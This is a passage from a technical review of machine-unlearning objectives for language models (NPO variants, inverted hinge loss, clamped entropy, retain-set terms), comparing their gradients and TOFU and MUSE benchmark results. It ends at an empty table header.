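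$$w_i=\frac{2p_i^\beta}{p_i^\beta+p_{\text{ref},i}^\beta}$$

In TNPO, the gradient that lowers a token's probability weakens only when that token itself has become less likely. A single token's log-probability falls much less than a whole answer's, so TNPO needs a larger $\beta$. In the paper, $\beta$ was 4 or 5, compared with 0.5 for NPO.

The next table gives results for Llama-2-7B on the 5% TOFU task, with a KL term on the retain set. The extraction scores measure how much of the original answers the model still stores, so a good method has a low score on the forget set and a high one on the retain set. The forget-quality values are p-values converted from the paper's natural logarithms.

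| Method | Forget quality | Model utility | Extraction, forget set | Extraction, retain set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | $1\times10^{-14}$ | 0.63 | 0.77 | 0.83 |
| NPO | $5\times10^{-5}$ | 0.53 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| WGA | $8\times10^{-8}$ | 0.64 | 0.005 | 0.47 |
| TNPO | $1\times10^{-14}$ | 0.63 | 0.016 | 0.50 |

WGA and TNPO removed more of the answers meant to be forgotten than NPO did, and kept far more of those meant to be retained. But NPO came closer to the retrained model, and TNPO's forget quality was no better than before unlearning. WGA is the paper's preferred method because the goal there is to erase as much as possible. NPO would be the better choice for matching a retrained model. The ranking also depends on the model. On the same task with Phi-1.5, a smaller model, forget quality was 0.27 for WGA, 0.11 for TNPO and 0.0004 for NPO.

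### The inverted hinge loss

Gradient ascent lowers the correct token's probability without specifying what should replace it. Cha, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs*, chose the model's second choice as the replacement. If $p$ is the probability of the correct token and $q$ that of its strongest competitor $v^\star$, their inverted hinge loss is

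$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}}=1+p-q$$

This loss always lies between 0 and 2. Its gradients on the logits are

$$\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}}}{\partial z_y}=p(1-p+q),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}}}{\partial z_{v^\star}}=-q(1-q+p),\qquad\frac{\partial\mathcal{L}_{\text{IHL}}}{\partial z_v}=p_v(q-p)\ \text{ for the rest}$$

Under the inverted hinge loss, the push on the correct token contains the factor $p$, so it fades as the token becomes unlikely. Cha and colleagues also criticize gradient ascent for raising every other token in a large vocabulary. The difference between the two losses is modest at first. In the toy example about Carmen Montenegro's genre, the correct token "historical" starts at 0.90 and "romance" at 0.07. "Romance" gains 70% as much logit as "historical" loses under gradient ascent, and 84% as much under the inverted hinge loss. After "romance" overtakes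 "historical", the inverted hinge loss also starts lowering all the remaining tokens.

The loss is lowest when the model is certain of the competitor, so training on it reinforces the squeezing effect. This keeps the text fluent, but the model ends up confident in one wrong answer, whereas a retrained model would usually spread its probability over several answers.

Cha and colleagues tested the inverted hinge loss on GPT-Neo models with sets of 32 passages that the models had memorized from their pre-training data. They compared it with GradDiff, which has the same retain term, and stopped each run when the model recited the passages no better than text it had never seen. For the model with 125 million parameters, perplexity on general text rose from 17.8 to 54.2 with GradDiff but only to 18.1 with the inverted hinge loss. The two methods gave almost equal perplexity at 1.3 billion parameters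 (10.8 and 11.0), but at 2.7 billion it was again lower with the inverted hinge loss (10.7) than with GradDiff (17.9).

On TOFU, the same researchers trained small LoRA adapters instead of all the weights. With Llama-2-7B on the 10% task and the smallest adapters, the inverted hinge loss kept utility at 0.64, against 0.47 for NPO. But it barely forgot anything. The forget answers still had an average per-token probability of 0.87, and forget quality was $4\times10^{-15}$, against $3\times10^{-6}$ for NPO. It succeeded only when the researchers also built the initial adapters from the existing weights that mattered more to the forget set than to the retain set. Forget quality then reached 0.29, with utility at 0.63. The same method failed on Phi-1.5, where forget quality was $10^{-12}$, against $3\times10^{-5}$ for NPO.

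### Clamped entropy

Entropy measures how uncertain a prediction is. For the distribution $p_t$ at position $t$ it is $H(p_t)=-\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$, which ranges from 0, when the model is certain, to $\log V$, when all $V$ tokens in the vocabulary are equally likely. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, forget by raising the entropy at each of the $N$ positions in the forget text, but only up to a fraction $\tau$ of the maximum:

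$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CE-clamp}}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\left(0,\;\tau\log V-H(p_t)\right)$$

The loss lies between 0 and $\tau\log V$. Once the model's prediction at a position is uncertain enough, the gradient there is exactly zero, whereas NPO's weight only shrinks toward zero.

A model at this stopping point is still very different from a retrained model. A prediction with entropy $\tau\log V$ is as uncertain as an even choice among $V^\tau$ tokens. With Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000, that means 179 tokens for $\tau=0.5$ and about 11,000 for $\tau=0.9$. The loss pushes predictions toward this uncertainty at every position, including those where any competent model would predict "the". Text sampled from such predictions would be close to random.

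Toufikuzzaman and colleagues combine the entropy loss with LoRA adapters and a training loop that repairs retained knowledge before each forgetting step. On the Harry Potter half of MUSE, the full method scored 0.818 on a composite of forgetting and retention, against 0.753 for SimNPO. This comparison doesn't show how much the entropy loss itself contributed. The scoring also favours the method. On TOFU's 1% task with Llama-3.2-1B, it scored at least 0.800 on a similar composite, while the retrained model scored only 0.655, because the composite rewards making the forget answers as unlikely as possible. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.7, found almost no leakage of the forgotten facts, but it graded answer quality only on the retain set, so nonsense on the forget set was not penalised.

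### The gradients side by side

The table below shows how hard each loss pushes down the correct token's logit, per unit of learning rate. It assumes:

- a one-token answer with a reference probability of 0.9, so that NPO and TNPO coincide;
- a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and $\tau=0.9$ for clamped entropy;
- no retain term and no rescaling by the optimizer.

For the inverted hinge loss and clamped entropy, the result also depends on how the other tokens share the remaining probability. "One rival" means that a single wrong token has all of it.

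| Loss | $p=0.9$ | $p=0.1$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 0.10 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| NPO, $\beta=0.1$ | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.67 |
| NPO, $\beta=1$ | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| SimNPO, $\beta=2.5$, $\gamma=0$ | 0.087 | 0.006 | $6\times10^{-8}$ |
| WGA, $\alpha=5$ | 0.059 | $9\times10^{-6}$ | $10^{-15}$ |
| Inverted hinge, one rival | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.002 |
| Clamped entropy, one rival | 0.20 | −0.20 | −0.007 |
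| Clamped entropy, even spread | 1.13 | 0 | 0 |

With $\beta=0.1$, NPO on a single token still behaves much like gradient ascent at $p=0.001$, though its updates would weaken sooner on a long answer. SimNPO and WGA have nearly stopped updating the model by $p=0.1$.

The negative values for clamped entropy mean that the loss raises the correct token's logit. When a wrong token dominates, the quickest way to increase entropy is to take probability from that token, and some of it goes back to the correct one. Clamped entropy is thus the only loss in the table that counteracts squeezing.

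### Adding good answers

An alternative to weakening the push is to give the model something to learn at the same time. Pang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Label Smoothing Improves Gradient Ascent in LLM Unlearning*, pair each forget example with $K-1$ "normal" examples. On TOFU these are the most similar questions in the retain set, or a reply such as "I don't know" if none is similar enough. For news and books, GPT-4o-mini writes them. Their method, smoothed gradient ascent, sets the balance with a smoothing rate $r$:

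$$w_{\text{forget}}=-\left(1-\frac{K-1}{K}\,r\right),\qquad w_{\text{normal}}=-\frac{r}{K}\ \text{ for each normal example}$$

The model learns examples with positive weights and forgets those with negative weights. At $r=0$ the method is plain gradient ascent. A positive $r$ makes the model unlearn the normal examples too, so useful values of $r$ are negative. With $K=5$ and $r=-4$, the forget example has a weight of −4.2 and each normal example has a weight of +0.8.

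These weights always add up to −1. As $r$ becomes more negative, learning and forgetting approach equal strength, and the method increasingly resembles GradDiff with a retain set chosen to be close to the forget set. This should protect the knowledge most at risk from sharing parameters with what is being forgotten. But the forgetting part is still gradient ascent on an unbounded loss, now with a larger coefficient, and nothing weakens it as the model forgets.

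Pang and colleagues derive a formula for the rate $r$ that makes the update as short as possible. This rate changes during training, so in practice they fix $r$ in advance and compare several values. On TOFU's 1% task with OPT-2.7B, the best setting reached a forget quality of 0.40, against 0.03 for NPO with a retain term, at slightly lower utility (0.475 against 0.484). Forget quality is a p-value, and with 40 questions these two values correspond to gaps of about 8 and 13 questions between the cumulative curves. With Llama-2-7B, the best forget quality was 0.007, the same as for plain gradient ascent and below the 0.05 threshold.

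### Bounding the adapter weights

Garg and colleagues, whose theorem links ascent to growing weights in the feedforward layers, leave the GradDiff loss unchanged and limit the weights instead. They take the product $AB^\top$ that a LoRA adapter adds to the frozen weights and pass every entry of it through a bounded function $\phi$, either the hyperbolic tangent or a sine, $\sin(\omega u)$ with a frequency $\omega$:

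$$W=W_0+\phi\left(AB^\top\right)$$

No entry can then add more than 1 to a weight, however long training lasts. In a run of 1,000 steps on Phi-1.5, the gradient norm reached about $10^5$ with an ordinary adapter but stayed between 10 and 100 with the sine. The method cannot be used for full fine-tuning, because applying $\phi$ to the original weights would overwrite what they had learned.

The cap alone is unlikely to explain the stability. Gradient ascent can ruin a 7-billion-parameter model while changing each weight by less than 0.001, so a limit of 1 still allows collapse. The sine may also help because its slope changes sign as $u$ moves, so ascent cannot keep pushing a weight in the same direction. That explanation does not apply to the hyperbolic tangent, which always slopes upwards and gave weaker results.

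On the 10% TOFU task with Phi-1.5, the sine version reached a forget quality of 0.94 and kept utility at 0.52, the same as before unlearning. The hyperbolic tangent version reached a forget quality of 0.34 and a utility of 0.49. For NPO, the paper lists $2.6\times10^{-5}$ and 0.37 under full fine-tuning, but these figures are identical to those Cha and colleagues report for NPO with their smallest LoRA adapters. An earlier method in the same table, which maximizes entropy on the forget set, is a stronger baseline. It reached a forget quality of 0.79 with utility at 0.52, and with 400 questions the difference between 0.79 and 0.94 amounts to only a few questions.

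The forgetting loss still has no lower bound, so the method can also forget too much. On the MUSE news articles, it lowered verbatim memorization to 0.8 and knowledge memorization to 5.2, compared with 20.8 and 33.1 for the retrained model.

### Choosing which words to forget

Most words in a forget-set answer don't contain the information to be forgotten. In "Aysha Al-Hashim predominantly wrote in the genre of Love Inspired", the question already supplies the name, and only the last two words contain the fact. Unlearning the whole sentence also lowers the probability of words that other answers also use.

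*Not All Tokens Are Meant to Be Forgotten* labels words as general or unwanted before training, using either ChatGPT-4 or DistilBERT, a small model that fills in blanks. With DistilBERT, a word counts as general if the model can predict it from the rest of the answer, and as unwanted otherwise.

Applying NPO only to the unwanted words turned out not to be enough. On the 5% TOFU task, NPO on whole answers reduced utility from 0.76 to 0.11, a fall of 86%, and NPO on the selected words still reduced it by 74%. The loss on the general words rose even though no part of the objective targeted them, as one would expect when all predictions share the same weights. The researchers therefore added ordinary training on the general words, which slowed the decline, and replaced NPO with a loss on the raw logits of the unwanted words $\hat y$:

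$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LPL}}=-\frac{2}{\beta}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|\hat y|}\sum_{i=1}^{|\hat y|}\left(z_i^{\text{ref}}-z_i^{\theta}\right)\right)\right]$$

Here $z_i$ is the logit of the $i$-th unwanted token. As in NPO, the gradient shrinks as the logit falls below its reference value. Unlike NPO's loss, this one has no gradient on the other tokens' logits, so if only the target logit moves, the others keep their relative odds. In the toy example, "romance", "crime" and "poetry" would end at 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, whereas gradient ascent gives "romance" nearly all the probability. In a real network, the logits depend on shared weights, so the odds are not preserved exactly. In the paper's tests, the combined method achieved roughly the same forgetting as NPO and kept most of the model's utility.

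A second approach lets the model itself indicate the important words during training. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, observe that a model is usually sure about function words and less sure about names and facts. They weight the gradient-ascent update for each token by its entropy $H_i$, scaled so that the weights add up to the number of tokens $n$:

$$w_i=\frac{n\,H_i}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}H_j}$$

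When the weights were compared with annotations of the words that carry each TOFU answer, entropy separated these words from the rest better than any other weighting scheme tested, while WGA and TNPO did no better than chance. A model that has memorized an answer gives both "the" and the secret name a probability near 1, so the probability of the correct token does not distinguish them.

Entropy weighting changes how strongly the loss acts on each token but doesn't reduce its overall strength, because the weights always add up to $n$. The loss is still unbounded, and the method depends on a retain term and a limited number of epochs. On the 10% TOFU task with Llama-3.2-1B, the model's average probability for the informative words was 0.415 after entropy weighting, within 0.2% of the retrained model's value, and 0.568 after NPO. Forget quality was 0.32 for entropy weighting and 0.09 for NPO.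 With Llama-2-7B, NPO had the higher forget quality, at 0.47 compared with 0.01 for entropy weighting.

### Forgetting without gradient ascent

Huang and colleagues, who argue that fine-tuning should never reverse an earlier gradient, begin by doing the opposite of unlearning. Their method, model extrapolation (MOX), trains a copy of the original model to memorize the forget set even better, with a KL term that holds its predictions on the retain set in place. It then moves the original weights $\theta_{\text{ref}}$ away from those of the memorizing copy $\theta_{\text{mem}}$:

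$$\theta_{\text{forget}}=\theta_{\text{ref}}+\alpha\left(\theta_{\text{ref}}-\theta_{\text{mem}}\right)$$

If the copy takes one small step down the forget loss, the extrapolated model takes a step $\alpha$ times as long up the same loss. MOX therefore still moves the weights in an ascent direction, but it gets that direction from descent training, in which gradients shrink as the copy learns. The total distance is finite, and $\alpha$ sets it directly. The method relies on the network being roughly linear around its original weights, and it uses no more information than NPO does about where a retrained model would lie.

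On TOFU with Llama-2-7B, MOX's forget quality rose from 0.015 at $\alpha=0.5$ to 0.063 at $\alpha=4$, then fell to 0.032 at $\alpha=8$. Its best version, which averages successive extrapolated models, reached 0.068 with a utility of 0.65. NPO scored 0.007 with a utility of 0.63, and SimNPO scored 0.017 with a utility of 0.65. Of these three methods, only MOX passed the 0.05 threshold, though narrowly. DPO also passed, with 0.054. Subtracting a memorizing model trained without the KL term gave a forget quality of only 0.007.

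Partial Model Collapse, a method from ICLR 2026, keeps the unwanted answers out of the training loss. The model generates its own answers to the forget-set questions and then trains on them. Generative models tend to lose information when they train repeatedly on their own output, and the method deliberately causes this for the selected questions. Since every update raises the probability of some text, the loss cannot diverge as it does in gradient ascent. However, the model will keep producing an answer it has not yet forgotten, so progress depends on favouring samples that leave that answer out.

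### How much the NPO baseline varies

Nearly all these methods report an improvement over NPO, but NPO's score varies widely between papers. On the 1% TOFU task with Llama-2-7B, its forget quality is 0.77 according to Koh and colleagues, 0.27 in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, 0.003 according to Pang and colleagues, and 0.0001 with the smallest LoRA adapters that Cha and colleagues tested. With those adapters, the forget answers still had a per-token probability of 0.99 after NPO, so the training had hardly changed them. A new method can therefore beat NPO by a wide margin in one paper with a score lower than NPO's in another.

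Koh and colleagues retested WGA and TNPO against NPO on three Llama models and all three TOFU tasks. On every model, NPO had better average forget quality than both, while WGA had a lower average utility loss than NPO. These results may have been influenced by how they chose settings. They picked the configuration with the smallest product of forgetting error and utility loss, and a run that forgets little can score well on that product if it also does little damage.

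## Protecting the rest of the model: training on retained text or staying close to the original

Most of the methods above add a second term to the forgetting loss, computed on the retain set. It usually takes one of two forms. The retain-training term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which trains the model to predict the true next tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)=-\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

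The KL term ignores the true tokens. At each position of a retained text $s$, it compares the current model's whole distribution over the vocabulary with the reference model's:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KL}}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\in\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\frac{1}{|s|}\sum_i\sum_v\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s_{<i})\,\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(v\mid s_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(v\mid s_{<i})}\right]$$

Maini and colleagues use this version. Zhang and colleagues swap the two models, as does *A mean teacher algorithm for unlearning of language models* (2025). The order matters because KL divergence is not symmetric. Suppose the current model gives a token a probability of 0.1 and the reference model gives it a probability of one in a million. The penalty is about 0.11 with the reference model first and 1.06 with the current model first. Putting the current model first therefore penalizes stray rare words much more,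 while putting the reference model first mainly penalizes the loss of words that were likely under the reference model.

### The two pushes on three tokens

With the reference model first, the KL term is cross-entropy with the reference model's probabilities as the labels, plus a constant. If $p_v$ is the current probability of token $v$ and $q_v$ the reference probability, one step of training changes the logit of $v$ in proportion to

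$$\mathbf{1}[v=y]-p_v\ \text{ for retain training},\qquad q_v-p_v\ \text{ for the KL term}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[v=y]$ is 1 for the true token and 0 for all others. The next table applies this to a made-up retained author who writes crime novels. The possible next words are "crime", "horror" and "poetry", in that order, and the original model gives them 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10.

| State of the model | Current probabilities | Push from retain training | Push from the KL term |
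|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 0.70, 0.20, 0.10 | +0.30, −0.20, −0.10 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Damaged by forgetting | 0.50, 0.20, 0.30 | +0.50, −0.20, −0.30 | +0.20, 0, −0.20 |
| More certain than before | 0.90, 0.07, 0.03 | +0.10, −0.07, −0.03 | −0.20, +0.13, +0.07 |

The KL term has no gradient at the start, because the model is still identical to the original. Its gradient appears only once forgetting has changed the predictions and grows with the change, so the term can limit damage but not prevent it. Training on retained text has a gradient from the first step until the model is certain of the true token. In the last row, the two terms move the probability of "crime" in opposite directions.

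Retain training can therefore teach the model something new. In *Constrained Entropic Unlearning* (2025), Entesari, Hatami and colleagues argue that this is unnecessary because holding the retain loss at its starting level would already preserve the model. Lowering it further can overfit the model to the retain set and interfere with forgetting. Their method uses the same cross-entropy on retained text, and it raised a Llama 3.1 8B model's utility on the 10% TOFU task from 0.628 to 0.725. Extra training on the retained authors is a likely cause of the increase, so high utility after unlearning does not prove that the model is otherwise unchanged.

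The KL term has the opposite weakness. If the original model predicts a wrong word, the term pulls the model being trained back toward that prediction. The original model also learned from the forget set, so the KL term preserves that knowledge too wherever it affects the original model's predictions on retained text.

The KL term also takes more memory and compute. A second copy of a 7-billion-parameter model takes about 14 GB of memory at two bytes per weight, and every retained batch must pass through it. Storing the reference predictions in advance instead would take about 64 kB per token for a vocabulary of 32,000, while NPO needs only one stored number per forget-set answer. A LoRA adapter makes the second copy unnecessary, because switching the adapter off restores the original model.

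The two pushes nearly coincide on text that the original model has memorized, such as TOFU's answers, because $q_v$ is close to 1 for the true token and to 0 for the rest. *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* still found that the KL term preserved retained performance better on TOFU, and recommends it as the default. One possible reason is that Maini and colleagues' KL term covers the question as well as the answer, while their retain-training loss covers only the answer. *Learning to Refuse* (2024), which trains models to decline questions about particular people, instead found that retain training balanced forgetting and retention better. With the KL term, the retain score in that paper rose gradually over the epochs, which is consistent with the term repairing damage after it occurs.

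### Why a retain term does not bound gradient ascent

Neither retain term can fall below zero, but the gradient-ascent loss can fall forever, so their sum has no lower bound unless every way of forgetting also harms the retain set. GradDiff with a retain weight of $\lambda$ comes to rest only where

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_f}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]=\lambda\,\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}_r}\left[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\right]$$

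The two gradients must point in the same direction, and the ratio of their lengths must be $\lambda$. This condition cannot hold while any weight has a nonzero gradient on the forget set but no effect on the retain set.

A model with two weights, $a$ and $b$, shows what happens. Let the retained token have probability $p_r=\sigma(a)$ and the forgotten token $p_f=\sigma(ca+b)$, where $c$ measures how much the two predictions share. Training with GradDiff changes the weights at the rates

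$$\frac{da}{dt}=\lambda(1-p_r)-c(1-p_f),\qquad\frac{db}{dt}=-(1-p_f)$$

Once the model has forgotten its target, $1-p_f$ is close to 1 and the shared weight $a$ settles where $p_r=1-c/\lambda$. With $c=0.2$, the retained token's probability ends at 0.80 for $\lambda=1$ and 0.96 for $\lambda=5$. If $\lambda$ is smaller than $c$, the weight never settles and the retained token's probability collapses too. With the KL term, the weight settles where $p_r=q-c/\lambda$, where $q$ is the token's original probability.

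No retained example uses the other weight, $b$, so it keeps falling at a constant rate and lowers any other prediction that depends on it. The retain set protects only the predictions it covers, and even those stay somewhat worse than before. Under NPO, the gradient from the forget loss fades, so $b$ falls more slowly and the retained token's probability can recover.

In practice, a retain set covers only a small part of what a model can do, and training may sample only a small part of that set. Maini and colleagues draw one random retained question for each forget-set question, to keep computation proportional to the size of the forget set. On the 1% task, this uses 40 per epoch, so five epochs cover at most 200 of the 3,960 retained questions.

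*Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives* reports that on TOFU, gradient ascent with a KL term reduced Llama-2-7B's utility from 0.63 to 0.54 on the 1% task and to zero on the 5% and 10% tasks. On the 10% task, Entesari and colleagues found that GradDiff kept a Llama 3.1 8B model's utility at 0.626, almost unchanged, but the model produced no text in response to forget-set questions. When Yin and colleagues ran GradDiff on the same task with a Llama 3 model of the same size, its utility collapsed. The balance between forgetting and utility evidently depends on details of training. Maini and colleagues saw it shift within single runs, as utility first dropped sharply while forget quality improved, then recovered while forget quality declined. They attribute this to unstable competition between the two losses.

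### How much weight to give the retain set

The retain term can improve forgetting as well as utility when it is paired with a forgetting loss that fades. Zhang and colleagues combined NPO with retain training on the 10% TOFU task and varied the retain weight from 0 to 5. Utility rose steadily with the weight. To their surprise, forget quality also rose between 0 and 2, but it fell between 2 and 5. AdamW largely cancels changes in the overall scale of the loss, so the weight changed the balance between the two terms rather than the step size.

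They conjecture that the retain term preserves sentence patterns and answer templates while the NPO term removes the specific facts, and that the two terms together bring the model closer to the retrained one. When the retain term's weight is above 2, the NPO term may be too weak in comparison to remove the facts.

A simpler explanation may be that NPO without a retain term pushes the answers past the retrained model's level, and some retain training pulls them back. Forget quality would rise under either explanation, so the sweep cannot distinguish them.

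The best weight for the retain loss also depends on how much the model has to forget. At the default weight of 1, NPO with retain training reached a forget quality of only about $10^{-3}$ when Zhang and colleagues removed half of the TOFU authors. With a weight of 5 it passed the 0.05 threshold, and with a weight of 12 it passed even when they removed 90%. Utility stayed above 0.55 in both cases. On the 10% task, however, a weight of 5 had hurt forgetting. Zhang and colleagues observe that the retain loss matters more for larger forget sets, which makes sense if each additional forgotten answer further damages the shared templates.

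Yin and colleagues offer a reason why too much weight on the retain term hurts. In their analysis, this term keeps the log-odds of the forgotten answers above a lower bound, which rises with the retain weight and with the overlap between the forget and retain sets. The overlap is large on the 10% TOFU task, where about 44% of the two-word sequences in the forget set also occur in the retain set. They support the bound with an argument about where training converges for losses such as NPO, but they assume it for GradDiff.

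### Which text to retain

TOFU's retain set consists of exact training data about authors of the same kind as those to be forgotten, which a developer would rarely have. Maini and colleagues expect suitable retain sets to be hard to find in practice, and suggest using text close in meaning to the forget set. *Opt-Out* (2024) similarly argues against using general text, because it may not teach the model to separate the person to be forgotten from related information. For each such person, it retains facts about ten others whose Wikipedia pages link to and from that person's page.

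*What Should LLMs Forget* (2026) found that the retained examples closest to the forget set in the model's internal representations lost the most ROUGE, so it samples those examples more often. General benchmarks can miss this damage. In *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026), GradDiff lowered a Mistral model's score on questions it should have retained from 53.1 to 39.2, while its MMLU score fell only from 65.3 to 64.6.

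"Close" can refer to the topic or to the form of the question. Chang and Lee (2025), in *Which Retain Set Matters for LLM Unlearning?*, separated the two. If the model has to forget J. K. Rowling, a question about Mark Twain is close by profession and one about Emma Watson is close by association. "When was Nelson Mandela born?" is close only because the forget set asks the same thing about Rowling. To measure closeness of form, they masked names and dates and counted the edits needed to turn one question into the other:

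$$\text{similarity}(s_1,s_2)=1-\frac{\text{edit distance}(s_1',s_2')}{\max(|s_1'|,|s_2'|)}$$

Here $s_1'$ and $s_2'$ are the masked questions. The birth-date questions about Rowling and Mandela become identical and score 1.

Chang and Lee tested this on the 1% TOFU task and on ten real public figures. Unlearning did the most damage to questions with the same form as the forgotten ones, especially when they were also close in topic. Using questions of that form as the retain set protected others like them best, and protected the remaining groups at least as well as the alternatives did. This supports Zhang and colleagues' idea that retain training preserves templates. It also complicates the earlier evidence from TOFU that damage spreads to similar material, because questions about the retained authors resemble those about the forgotten authors in both topic and form. The finding may not extend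 to books or scientific papers, since *Standard vs. Modular Sampling* (2025) attributes the effect to the question-answer format.

The choice of topic had a smaller effect in *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026). Replacing general Wikipedia text with neighbouring facts in the retain set raised the score on neighbouring questions from 0.564 to 0.584 with GradDiff, and from 0.603 to 0.616 with gradient ascent plus a KL term. Forgetting hardly changed. The gain was small even though these questions covered the same kind of material as the new retain set.

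A retain set close to the forget set also makes it harder to forget one while retaining the other. *How Hard Can It Be?* (2026) estimated the difficulty of unlearning from question-answer data and found it about 50% higher when the forget and retain sets were similar in meaning. Yin and colleagues avoid this conflict in their own method by adding a KL term on general instructions that share no examples with either set. They do this because gradients on names common to both sets could cancel out.

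The number of retained examples may matter less than their kind. *RA$^2$* (2026), a method for removing hazardous knowledge, cut its retain set from 500 Wikipedia passages to 25, repeating passages to keep the number of training presentations the same. MMLU accuracy was 56.6% with 500 passages, 56.0% with 25, and lowest with 250, at 52.9%. Scores on subjects near the forget set showed no clear trend. These results cover one method and one kind of general text, so they do not show that 25 examples could protect specific neighbouring facts.

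### Replacing the fixed weight

Several recent methods drop the fixed weight $\lambda$. Entesari and colleagues turn retention into a constraint:

$$\min_\theta\ \mathcal{L}_f(\theta)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)\leq\varepsilon,\qquad\varepsilon=(1+\alpha)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta_{\text{ref}})$$

The user chooses the tolerance $\alpha$. After a warm-up with a fixed weight, the algorithm adjusts $\lambda$ at every step with its own learning rate $\eta_\lambda$:

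$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\left(0,\ \lambda+\eta_\lambda\left(\mathcal{L}_{\text{RT}}(\theta)-\varepsilon\right)\right)$$

The weight rises while the retain loss is above the limit and falls, possibly to zero, while the loss is below it. The same $\alpha$ can permit very different amounts of damage. With $\alpha=0.5$, the typical token probability may fall from 0.990 to 0.985 for memorized text with a loss of 0.01, but from 0.135 to 0.050 for general text with a loss of 2.

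Entesari and colleagues combine the constraint with a loss that flattens the model's logits on the forget set. On TOFU, this combination usually scored best on their measure of forgetting, but the competing methods all used a retain weight of 1, and the comparison does not show how much of the result came from the constraint and how much from the new loss. Constraining the training loss also does not guarantee correct answers. On the MUSE news articles, their method lowered Llama-2-7B's score on retained questions from 0.555 to 0.397, while GradDiff lowered it to 0.482.

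*OFMU* (Asif and Mohammadi Amiri, 2025) gives forgetting priority. An inner loop takes a few ascent steps on the forget loss, with a penalty for similarity between the forget and retain gradients, and an outer step then lowers the retain loss. The outer step also penalizes the size of the inner gradient to keep the model near a solution of the inner problem. This penalty fits poorly with cross-entropy, whose gradient on the logits vanishes only when the model predicts the forget set perfectly. The penalty alone could therefore favour remembering, and the ascent steps have to counteract it. *BLUR* (2025) also replaces the weighted sum with a two-level problem.

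Another approach changes the gradients directly. If the forget gradient $g_f$ and the retain gradient $g_r$ conflict, meaning that their inner product is negative, an existing technique called PCGrad removes the conflicting part:

$$g_f\leftarrow g_f-\frac{\langle g_f,g_r\rangle}{\|g_r\|^2}\,g_r$$

*Modeling LLM Unlearning as an Asymmetric Two-Task Learning Problem* (2026) applied this to SimNPO with retain training on WMDP's biology text. The model recovered 94.0% of its original MMLU performance, up from 44.6%, with comparable forgetting. The paper's own method, SAGO, also constrains the signs of the combined gradient. It reached 96.0%, so most of the gain came from removing the conflict.

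This correction would not bound gradient ascent. In the two-weight model, it stops the forget update from lowering $a$, but $b$ still falls. SimNPO limits the fall in $b$ because its own updates shrink as unlearning proceeds. With a KL term, the correction would also do nothing on the first step, because the term's gradient is zero at that point.

*Unlearning Needs to be More Selective [Progress Report]* objects to repairing damage by training on a retain set, which it describes as resource-intensive and incomplete. It recommends restricting the unlearning updates so that they do less damage. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility*, do this with small adapters inside the network. They collect the activations that retained text produces, find the directions along which these activations are close to zero, and allow the adapters to act only along those directions.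 Because the full retain set is often unavailable, they approximate it with neighbouring and general text.

If $H_r$ is the matrix of retained activations and $E$ the permitted change to the adapter, the change in the adapter's output on retained text satisfies

$$\|E H_r\|_F\leq\sqrt{\gamma}\,\|E\|_F$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the overall size of a matrix and $\gamma$ is the threshold for counting a direction as nearly unused. A smaller $\gamma$ protects retained text better but leaves fewer directions for forgetting. If the forget set produces activations only along directions that retained text also uses, no permitted update can change them at all.

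## Results on fictitious authors

NPO and SimNPO come close to the retrained model on TOFU in settings where gradient ascent and GradDiff fail. How successful they appear depends on which score is used, which checkpoint the researchers report, and some features of the benchmark that make it an easy test.

### The first baselines

Maini and colleagues published the first results with the benchmark in 2024. Fine-tuning on the invented authors raised the ROUGE score of the models' answers from 0.36 to 0.98 for Llama-2-7B and from 0.44 to 0.87 for the smaller Phi-1.5. The researchers then ran gradient ascent, GradDiff and gradient ascent with a KL term for five epochs each.

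On the 1% task, the models stayed usable but were still easy to distinguish from the retrained model with the test. Forget quality never rose above 0.01 with Llama-2-7B or 0.001 with Phi-1.5, and no method exceeded 0.05 even with ten epochs of training. On the larger tasks, some runs reached high forget quality, but those models had become useless. In some runs, the model was producing gibberish within two epochs.

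Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results from the same kind of baseline on the 1% task, where several methods exceeded a forget quality of 0.05. This may be because they measured forget quality after every gradient step on that task and reported each method's peak.

### NPO and SimNPO on Llama-2-7B

Zhang and colleagues trained every method for ten epochs and averaged the results over five random seeds. On the 1% task, three versions of NPO reached a forget quality close to 1. On the 5% task, only NPO and its variants had a forget quality above 0.05. On the 10% task, only NPO with the retain-training term passed that threshold while keeping most of the model's utility.

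The same combination also passed when the researchers removed 20% and 30% of the authors. For these larger tasks, however, they still computed forget quality on the questions from the standard 10% forget set, to avoid writing new paraphrases and wrong answers for the other authors. The scores therefore cover only some of the authors the model was supposed to forget.

Fan and colleagues repeated the comparison and added SimNPO. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B, where NPO and SimNPO both include the retain-training term. "Retain ROUGE" is the overlap between the model's answers about the retained authors and the true answers.

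| Method | Forget quality, 5% | Utility, 5% | Retain ROUGE, 5% | Forget quality, 10% | Utility, 10% | Retain ROUGE, 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
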